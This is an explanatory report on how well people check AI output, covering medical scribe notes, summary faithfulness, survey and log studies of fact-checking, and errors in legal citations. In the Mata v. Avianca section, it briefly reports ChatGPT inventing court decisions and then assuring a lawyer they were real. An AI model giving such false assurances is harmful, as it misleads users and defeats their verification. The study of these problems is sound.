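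Krishna and colleagues compared this with a method in which people judge whether the source supports each clause of a summary, and the summary's score is the average of those judgments. People agreed much more closely when they judged clauses. The typical spread between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical articles. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging them all. But agreement does not show that the judgments are correct, and the method cannot find omissions because it checks only what the summary says.

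Longer sources make the problem worse, since few people will read a novel just to check a one-page summary of it. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five AI models summarised 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers then labelled each claim, with the text of the book at hand. They took about 11 hours per book, or a little over two hours for each summary of roughly 450 words.

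The readers judged about 90% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, to be faithful to the book, and 69% to 78% of those by the other four. Many false claims were plausible within the story. In one summary, a character's father pressured him to join the family business, when in the book the father was bribing people to get him his dream job. Half of the false claims took indirect reasoning to refute, because no single passage contradicted them. The readers also complained that summaries left out key events, and even the two strongest models gave too much weight to the end of the book.

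Kim and colleagues then tried to automate the check. Their best method gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time. It scored 58.2 out of 100 at identifying false claims. The score (F1) combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were false. They considered the method too unreliable to use.

Those models are now several generations old, and automatic checkers seem to have improved at judging what a summary contains. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of hospital-stay summaries on which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. However, agreement can be high just because most statements are true. A checker that accepted every claim would have agreed with the readers 90% of the time in the part of FABLES that Kim and colleagues used to test their checkers.

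Omissions remain much harder for automatic checkers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) copied medical notes and introduced a single error into each copy. They asked AI judges to score both versions against the consultation transcript, and counted how often the flawed copy scored lower. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge setups, the result was 79–94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. The judges worked without extended reasoning, to keep costs realistic, so these figures don't show the best that current models can do. A judge from a second model family did better on both kinds of error, but still did worse on omissions.

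### Notes drafted from a consultation

The most important present-day case is probably the AI scribe, a program that records and transcribes a medical consultation, then drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Regulators in Great Britain do not treat a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, on the grounds that a clinician reviews what it writes.

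The clinician usually checks the draft from memory. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Replaying a 15-minute consultation would take more than three times as long.

In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues, who work at the AI evaluation company Composo, put 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented some of the invented names and dates. Excluding errors of that kind, the figure is 24.8%.

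The errors resemble those in the meeting example:

- One note left out the diagnosis of gastroenteritis that the clinician had given the patient.
- Another moved sudden weight gain from the warning signs that call for urgent contact to the routine instructions about booking.
- A third recorded a heart test as done when the patient still had to arrange it.
- Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for consultations that had taken place by telephone.

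Clinicians who checked samples of these findings upheld nearly all of them, but the share of notes flagged depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, the models flagged 28% under the original instructions, which told them to reject any suspected error they could defensibly reject. When Fox and colleagues told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it flagged 97%.

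Other studies also find errors in every product they test. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from seven scribes with transcripts of eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Doctors rated 18.8% of the invented statements as serious, compared with 5.3% of the omissions, but omissions were so common that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

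AI notes are not necessarily worse than the notes clinicians write themselves. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). O'Kane and colleagues likewise report that AI omits less than clinicians do but invents more. A clinician writing from memory leaves out what they have forgotten, and an AI scribe can include some of it. But the clinician then has to judge statements about parts of the consultation they no longer remember.

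Scribes may also weaken the memory that the review depends on. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists who had tried a scribe with actors playing the patients. One described the relief of no longer having to remember the whole conversation. The scribe let the psychiatrists give patients their full attention, and one actor thought the psychiatrists noticed nervous movements sooner. But someone who tries less hard to remember a conversation may be less able to check a note about it afterwards.

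Sometimes a clinician remembers the consultation perfectly and still can't catch an error in the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The first scribe repeated 11 of them in the note, and the second repeated 12. In ten of the mistakes, the interpreter misreported the patient's words. The first scribe repeated 8 of these, and the second repeated all 10. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same wrong version, so the note agrees with what they remember.

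### How much review removes

Fox and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors a signing clinician would have caught. O'Kane and colleagues report an encouraging result for an older technology, speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only turns spoken words into text, and when it gets a word wrong, the sentence often stops making sense, which helps a reviewer notice. A scribe's errors tend to come in sentences that make sense, so reviewers usually lack this clue.

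There is less evidence on notes drafted by language models. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented statement, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the statement, but the least experienced one left it in.

The same audit looked at notes that the six physicians had written without AI, and found that 21 of 36 (58%) left out the same items as the AI drafts. According to the study, this suggests that the missing items were not very important. It could also mean that physicians and AI models tend to overlook the same things. If so, physicians reviewing AI drafts would miss many of the omissions.

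Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the changes that 73 clinicians made to 200 notes. The clinicians mostly corrected clinical content, and 40% of their edits concerned tests, procedures or orders. In one medication edit, a clinician changed a patient's dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. So clinicians check content as well as style. But a study of edits includes only the errors that people noticed.

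### Why omissions are harder to spot

O'Kane and colleagues say that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader has to think of the missing item without any prompt, whereas an invented statement is on the page, where the reader can question it.

The argument is convincing, but the direct evidence is mixed. Fox and colleagues collected the published figures on human reviewers in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In one study, physicians approving AI-drafted replies to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of other errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions. People clearly miss many omissions, but it is less certain that they miss them more often than insertions. Neither result settles what happens when people can check only against memory, which is where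 the argument is strongest.

Omissions are also harder to define, because every summary has to leave most things out. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a dose in the note is right, but whether a missing detail belonged there is a matter of judgement that depends on who will read the note and why. This probably explains much of the disagreement between studies about how common omissions are. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three earlier studies, but only 23% in their own. Their AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of the suspected inventions and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. They often rejected a suspected omission because they rated the missing item as unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note.

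### When physicians' ratings are the measure

Some studies measure the quality of AI notes by asking the physicians who were at the visit, so the limits of memory affect the results. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included without the AI. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit.

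The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. They thought 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. A physician who had forgotten a detail would not have noticed that the draft left it out, so the true share with omissions may well be higher. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could have biased the ratings, though they think same-day reviews reduced the problem. They suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts.

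In the trial, physicians also left 14.9% of a separate set of 960 notes unedited. They may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since the physicians in the survey had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But a flawless note and a note whose errors nobody noticed both end up unedited and highly rated.

General quality scores can also hide errors. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI notes often scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that averaged scores did not consistently reflect clinical safety. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated notes from all six scribes they tested as good to excellent, although no scribe was consistently free of errors.

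### Can a wrong summary change the memory?

Reading a summary might also alter the memory that people check it against. Psychologists have repeatedly led people to remember events that never happened. In the original "Lost in the Mall" experiment, 25% of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, as did 35% in a larger replication.

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that people who had seen an event formed more false memories of it when a chatbot interviewed them and confirmed details that were wrong.

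No published experiment seems to have tested whether a wrong summary also creates false memories in people who attended the meeting or consultation. The witness study is only indirect evidence, since a chatbot that confirms a false detail in conversation probably has a stronger influence than one wrong line in a document. But people also tend to trust the minutes of a meeting, and may read them several times. If summaries do have this effect, everyone who reads the summary of the app meeting could remember Tom promising the budget by Friday. Writing down the main points before opening the summary would be an easy precaution.

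### Giving the reader the source back

One remedy is to link each statement in a summary to the passage or the moment in the recording that supports it, so that a reader can check the statement in seconds. This should work well for some errors. For example, a link from "Testers found the app slow" would lead to the remark that two of the eight had found it slow on old phones.

A link is less useful when nothing in the source supports the statement. For Tom's deadline, the software could link to the moment when he agreed to revise the budget. A careful listener would notice that he didn't mention Friday there, but would have to listen to the rest of the meeting to be sure he never did.

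Krishna and colleagues found that having software point people to the source sentences that match each part of a summary helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. Short passages can also leave out context that the checker needs. In FABLES, an AI checker did worse with the quotations that readers had picked out as evidence than with the whole book. One reader said the only accurate citation for some claims would be the entire book. Newer models can probably choose better passages than the 2023 software did, but they can't find support for a statement that has none.

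Links do nothing for omissions, because there is no statement to link from. To find those, someone has to start from the source, list the important facts and look for each one in the summary. Fox and colleagues had AI models do this in two ways, and tested them on notes from which they had removed one fact:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
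| List and check the facts in a single step | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better than the ordinary AI judges but still missed most of the omissions. They did worst when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. On real notes from the three commercial scribes, the first method flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission and 22.4% of those with no known error, though some of these may have had omissions nobody had found.

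The first method usefully names the fact that may be missing. When it flagged real notes that had a known omission, about three quarters of its warnings named the right fact. The clinician then only has to decide whether that fact belongs in the note, which is much easier than trying to remember what might be missing. This is an example of Christiano's point that confirming a flaw can be easier than finding it.

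A simpler aid is a template that lists the topics a note should cover. The scribe in Bokhari and colleagues' study marked topics that had not come up as "not done", which is how one psychiatrist noticed that they had forgotten to ask about forensic history (any past trouble with the law). A template can reveal that nobody discussed a topic, but not that a detail is missing from a topic the note covers.

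Links and fact lists both require someone to keep the recording or transcript. O'Kane and colleagues report that products differ in how long they keep these, and recommend automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a clinician who later doubts a line in the note may have only their memory to check it against.

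## How often people check AI output

A good check removes no errors if nobody runs it. Suppose people check a fraction *c* of the wrong outputs they receive, and their check has a miss rate of *m*. The share of wrong outputs that get through is then

1 − *c*(1 − *m*)

If people check half of the wrong outputs and miss the errors in 40% of those, 70% of the wrong outputs get through. Even if they caught every error in the outputs they checked, half would still get through because nobody checked them.

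Researchers have measured checking in several ways that are easy to confuse. Surveys ask people how often they check, but a doctor could truthfully say that she reads every AI-drafted letter, even if she spends ten seconds on each and misses most of the errors. Logs record what people do on a screen, such as opening a cited source. Surveys and logs usually cover right and wrong outputs together, so they give only a rough idea of *c*. Experiments with planted errors measure how many wrong outputs people accept, which is the whole expression above, but researchers often can't tell from them whether someone skipped the check or did it badly.

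*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle plausible but false answers from AI systems. All 18 studies it compares looked at whether people relied on the answers, but only six looked at whether people checked them. Researchers have often assumed what people do between receiving a false answer and relying on it.

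### What people say

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe write in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and that fewer than one in three users regularly check it. Both figures come from large international surveys, but the survey questions did not exactly match these claims.

The 66% comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The team surveyed people through online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, the study covers more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries.

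KPMG (2025) asked employees how often at work they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Of those who answered, 34% said never, 24% said rarely, and 42% said sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure includes everyone who did not say never, so it would include an employee who once sent an AI-written email without checking it but checked everything else.

Answers to another question in the same survey could support almost the opposite conclusion. Employees reported how often they practised five careful habits, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it. For each habit, 4% to 7% said they never did it, and 42% to 56% said they did it most of the time or always. Together, the answers to the two questions suggest that most employees who use AI check some of its output and use some without checking.

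KPMG acknowledges that people may also understate their own carelessness, even though the survey was anonymous. While 47% said they had used AI at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. The gap doesn't prove that people understated their own misuse, because many colleagues can hear about one person's misuse. More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and they could only report the mistakes they knew about.

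The claim that fewer than a third of users check AI output comes from German slides by another accounting firm, EY (2025), about a survey of 15,060 people in 15 countries. In the survey, 31% agreed with a statement that translates as "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability". EY's heading for the slide is that fewer than a third of users check what AI produces for them, and The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* lists the figures for each country as "review rates".

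But people who feel they have to check AI output don't necessarily check it, and others might check out of habit without feeling they have to. EY's figure for editing has a similar problem. The 19% agreed that they still had to put a lot of work into AI output before they could use it, and someone who always corrects a few words would probably disagree with that statement.

Only 24% of Americans agreed that they have to check AI output, compared with 38% to 42% of people in South Korea, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where agreement was highest. The Decoder suggests that Americans may see less need to check because they find AI useful and accurate. The comparison between countries gives this little support, since the five countries with the highest agreement are also the most comfortable with AI, according to the index in EY's *How a license to lead can transform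 human potential* (2025). Perhaps people there use AI more and have therefore run into more of its errors.

Many programmers also report that they don't always check AI output, even though they can often test it by running it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from drawing attention to this gap. "Always" is also a strict standard, since a programmer who checks everything except throwaway scripts would not meet it.

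None of these questions separates low-stakes uses, such as writing a birthday message, from high-stakes ones, such as preparing a tax return. Ryser and colleagues ran their own survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, and let them answer in their own words. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote that they trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. The true share is probably higher, since this counts only people who thought to mention it.

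Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not always reduce trust. In the same survey, 82% of users had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had come across them, but 49% said the experience had not changed their trust. Some of these people were presumably already wary.

For some uses of AI, people can no longer check the output before it takes effect. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets, and 16% said they had used AI that acts on their behalf without human intervention in the past six months. One in ten had used an AI agent to buy something. A buyer can check such an order only after the agent has placed it.

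### What the logs record

Logs don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but they miss anything that happens off the screen. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran the largest log study of checking. For its AI Fluency Index (2026), it had an AI model look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Fact-checking by users was the rarest, appearing in 8.7% of the conversations.

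About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave clearer instructions in these conversations but questioned the result less:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
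| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |

The figures imply that users checked facts in about 9.2% of ordinary conversations and 5.5% of those with an artifact, so the 3.7-point drop is a fall of around 40%. It is surprising that users questioned Claude's reasoning less in artifact conversations, because those conversations had more refinement. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several exchanges were much more likely to question Claude's reasoning.

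Anthropic suggests that people may not see a need to question work that looks finished. But it also points out that people may check artifacts in ways the log doesn't record, such as running the code, trying the app or showing a draft to a colleague. Running a program is the obvious way to check it, so the log probably misses more checking of programs than of ordinary answers. The log also doesn't show when someone compares an answer with what they already know. And a conversation about a website's colour scheme may contain few facts to check.

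The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. It leaves out people who ask one question, read the answer and leave, and who therefore can't have challenged Claude's answer in the conversation. The users were also probably early adopters, who may check more or less than other people. So 8.7% is a fair measure of how often these users visibly checked facts in the chat, but it could be far from the share of conversations in which they checked facts at all.

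Opening a cited source is one of the easiest checks, since many chatbots put a link beside the claim. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports how 12 undergraduates used the sources in answers from nine chatbots. The researchers asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the sources.

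With every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked the sources less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Even so, the students' satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

The students did not check sources more when the sources were worse. Ouyang and Narechania had rated the accuracy of each chatbot's sources from 1 to 4, and the averages ranged from 2.27 for Qwen to 3.25 for ChatGPT. The students rarely opened Qwen's sources either. If anything, they put the most effort into checking ChatGPT's, which were the most accurate. They would have had to open a source to notice that it was bad.

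Twelve students are too few to say much about people in general, and they lost nothing by getting an answer wrong. The rates may also sound worse than they are, because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 sources per answer. If 12% is the share of all sources that students clicked, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check for a question about why leaves change colour.

### Programmers and clinicians who reject AI work

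Some professionals reject a lot of what AI gives them. Bhati describes SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Users kept only 44% of the agents' code in their commits, and they corrected the agent, interrupted it or otherwise pushed back in 44% of turns.

The averages combine very different ways of working, though. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote virtually all of the committed code, and in 23% people wrote all of it. Discarded code is also weak evidence of careful checking, because an agent may have replaced its own first attempt or the user may have changed their mind. Much of the pushback was probably about obvious problems, such as a program that crashed or a page that looked wrong. The agents' code in this dataset had more security vulnerabilities than the code people wrote, and vulnerabilities are easy to miss because insecure code usually runs.

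At the company that used AI to double its output of pull requests, people were still reviewing most of them at the end of the study. But the log records only that someone reviewed a change, and a reviewer can approve hundreds of lines after a glance.

Clinicians can be even more selective. In a trial at Stanford, an AI model drafted replies to patients' messages, and the 162 clinicians analyzed used the drafts for an average of only 20% of replies (Garcia et al., 2024). In the Davis trial of AI scribes, clinicians edited most of the notes.

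A clinician who ignores a draft avoids most of its errors, but may have ignored it because it was too long or because typing "Yes, that's fine" was quicker, rather than because it was inaccurate. A low rate of use also doesn't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts they do send, since measuring that requires knowing which drafts are wrong.

### How many planted errors people accept

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Depending on the draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty version unedited.

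Their miss rate must have been at least that high, since a physician can soften the tone of a reply and leave the error in it. The physicians were qualified, the task was familiar, and the reply was short enough to read in full. But the exercise was a simulation, so they did not know the patients and nobody would come to harm. They might have been more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long day with a full inbox.

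In two experiments from 2026, people accepted many wrong AI answers even with tools for checking each answer displayed beside it.

In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang's *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 Americans who had university degrees but did not work in medicine answered eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an AI model's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow the model's links or search the web in a panel on the same page. Those who saw the answers without extra information opened a link for 56% of the questions and searched the web for 34%. They checked far more than the students did, probably because the questions were medical and the search tools were prominent.

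Participants still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. Checking the answer to a hard medical question takes some skill in finding and understanding the right source, and a layperson can misread a linked page. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and being very confident, but got 50% right, the score expected from guessing because each question had two possible answers.

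Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded the websites that 199 people visited while answering six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat. When the chatbot answered wrongly, it named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual.

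Most of these people checked either every question or none, so an average would describe them badly. Not counting other AI tools, 82 of them (41%) visited outside websites for all six questions, 63 (32%) did so for none, and only 54 did so for some but not others. There was no detectable difference in how often people looked elsewhere when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. In the formula, *c* was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so people's sense of when to check added very little.

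Visiting ordinary websites did not measurably improve accuracy either, but consulting another AI tool did. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search often turned up the same mistake the chatbot made. Checking would presumably work better on questions with a clear answer.

Both experiments probably overstate how often people check in daily life. The participants knew they were in a study. Yazan and colleagues also tracked which pages their participants opened, using a browser extension the participants had to install, put a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot, and paid a small bonus for accuracy. People at home have none of these reminders or incentives, though they may have more at stake.

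### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Many products tell users that AI can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. In another study, it helped people detect errors in three areas.

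A more specific kind of warning shows how uncertain the model is about its answer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave four groups the same answers and varied the uncertainty information shown with them. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and the fourth saw no uncertainty information.

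| What people saw | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 56% | 34% | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | No significant change | No significant change | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 32% | 25% | 67% | 65% |
| Shading on uncertain words | No significant change | No significant change | 73% | 65% |

The displays made no significant difference to how many answers people got right. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. They may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, but the experiment did not test this. The results also show why agreement is a poor measure of how often people check. Shading did not significantly reduce checking, and people who saw step scores checked less without agreeing more.

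Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the step scores led people to rely on the AI's own assessment of its reliability. Their concern is reasonable, because models are often overconfident and the same model produced both the scores and the answers. One participant reported not checking because the AI had summarised all the key information.

The detailed results are more favourable, however. People who saw step scores searched the web for 16% of the questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. The group without scores searched for 34% overall, and whether the AI was right made no significant difference to how often they searched. So the scores seem to have reduced searching mainly where there was no error to find. People who saw scores also accepted about as many wrong answers as those who didn't. This looks more like people saving effort than being less careful, at least for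 web searches, though one experiment with eight questions can't settle it.

### A friendlier chatbot

Yazan and colleagues gave half of the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a friendly one, which gave the same answers with emojis and friendly phrases, beginning with "Amazing question!" The friendly version did not significantly change whether people visited other websites, but in the study's statistical model it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer.

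The estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to a fourfold increase. The friendly manner also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because someone who rejected its answer could still choose another wrong option. If the effect is real, a log of website visits would not show it, because people would check as often as before but be more willing to accept the chatbot's answer afterwards.

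Trust in chatbots was much more strongly related to checking. In the model, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one fifteenth the odds of visiting an ordinary website. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so checking may also have affected trust. Participants with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out across all the questions.

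Participants were also more likely to visit a website when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot. This is sensible only if they can tell which questions are difficult for it, and thinking a question difficult also made them much more likely to reject right answers. Some people who check everything may be overestimating how difficult questions are for the chatbot, just as those who check nothing may be underestimating it.

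### Invented cases in court

In most of these studies, a full check would have taken some effort, but lawyers have skipped a check that takes minutes. Legal arguments usually cite earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that sound real, with names, dates and page numbers. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up in a legal database, though confirming that a real case supports the argument takes longer.

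The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over an injury on a flight. In 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. A database search would have taken about as long and would not have relied on ChatGPT.

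Lawyers have kept making the same mistake, even though the case was widely reported. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers over invented citations, treating them as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025. It covers people who represented themselves as well as lawyers.

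In these cases, a client could lose a claim, and a lawyer could lose money and reputation. So professionals sometimes skip a quick, reliable check even when the stakes are high. But we can't tell from a count of failures how common they are, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI and looked up every case. Those may be the great majority.

Courts are also unusually good at exposing false citations, because the opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up the cases and the judge may do so as well. An internal company report may have no reader with a motive to check its references.

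The law does not always expect people to verify the answers an AI gives them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on misleading information from the airline's chatbot. The customer could have checked it against the correct information elsewhere on the same website, but a Canadian tribunal still held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

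## Deciding how much to check

Checking costs time and money, so it can be sensible to leave some AI output unchecked. A check is worth making when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

The share of errors caught is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the miss rate. Suppose a company has AI prepare its invoices, 5% of them contain an error, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. Without any check, the company loses an average of $50 per invoice. It can buy a cheap check for $10 or a full check for $30:

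| Check | Share of errors caught | Loss prevented per invoice | Net gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, as the company believes | 90% | $45 | $35 |
| Full | 95% | $47.50 | $17.50 |
| Cheap, in reality | 30% | $15 | $5 |

The company does the arithmetic correctly but overestimates the share of errors the cheap check catches. As a result, it chooses that check and gives up $12.50 per invoice. The cheap check would be the better choice only if it caught more than 55% of the errors.

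Experience doesn't correct this belief, because the more errors a check misses, the better the work looks. The cheap check catches 15 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 invoices. A company that thinks the check catches 90% of errors will estimate the AI's error rate at 1.7% instead of 5%, and will calculate that a full check would lose about $14 per invoice. The company can discover its mistake only if someone finds the other 35 errors. Customers will probably complain if they pay too much, but they may not report paying too little.

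The rule also leaves out false rejections. If the cheap check rejects 10% of the correct invoices, and redoing each one costs $50, that adds an average cost of $4.75 per invoice and reduces the gain to 25 cents.

Errors can also build up when each step of a process uses the output of the step before. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a long chain of AI agents. Each step introduces a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches a share *ρ* of the errors inherited from earlier steps. In the long run, the share of wrong outputs is

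*g* / (*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*)

If *g* is 5%, this comes to 5.5% when the check catches 90% of inherited errors and 14.9% when it catches 30%. So in a chain, the error rate in the basic rule depends on how good the check is.

### Easier checks and higher stakes

If people roughly follow the rule, they should check more when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits was real, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

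The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which take much longer to solve unaided, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are tedious to follow, and people given them did no better than people who saw no route. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw that version accepted no wrong suggestions.

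Paying people more for correct answers also reduced how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In a separate experiment, 114 people received a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, perfect checking earns a person at most 10 cents more per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents more at the lower one. At $12 an hour, the rate in the other experiments, those amounts pay for 30 seconds and about half a second of work, so it is reasonable to skip the check when the bonus is 1 cent.

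In these experiments, though, following the line was a full check. They show that people respond to how much effort a working check takes, but making a poor check easier might only save effort. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers using three kinds of supporting information. One kind took noticeably more effort than the other two, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

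Later experiments on stakes also found an effect, but a limited one. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the rewards or feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They still followed most of its wrong advice. The experiment didn't test rewards and feedback separately, and few people outside a laboratory find out at once whether an answer was right.

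Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, which their chatbot almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for the chatbot's advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for participants with no money at stake, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. But they declined only 8% of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining them all. This fits the cost-benefit rule only if they thought the chatbot was much more reliable than it was.

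### When someone else bears the loss

Even people who know the true error and catch rates may check less than their employer would like. Suppose 5% of invoices contain an error, and each missed error costs the company $1,000 but costs the employee who let it through only $100. A check that catches 90% of errors and takes $10 worth of the employee's effort saves the company an average of $45 per invoice. It saves the employee only $4.50, less than the effort is worth, so the employee skips it.

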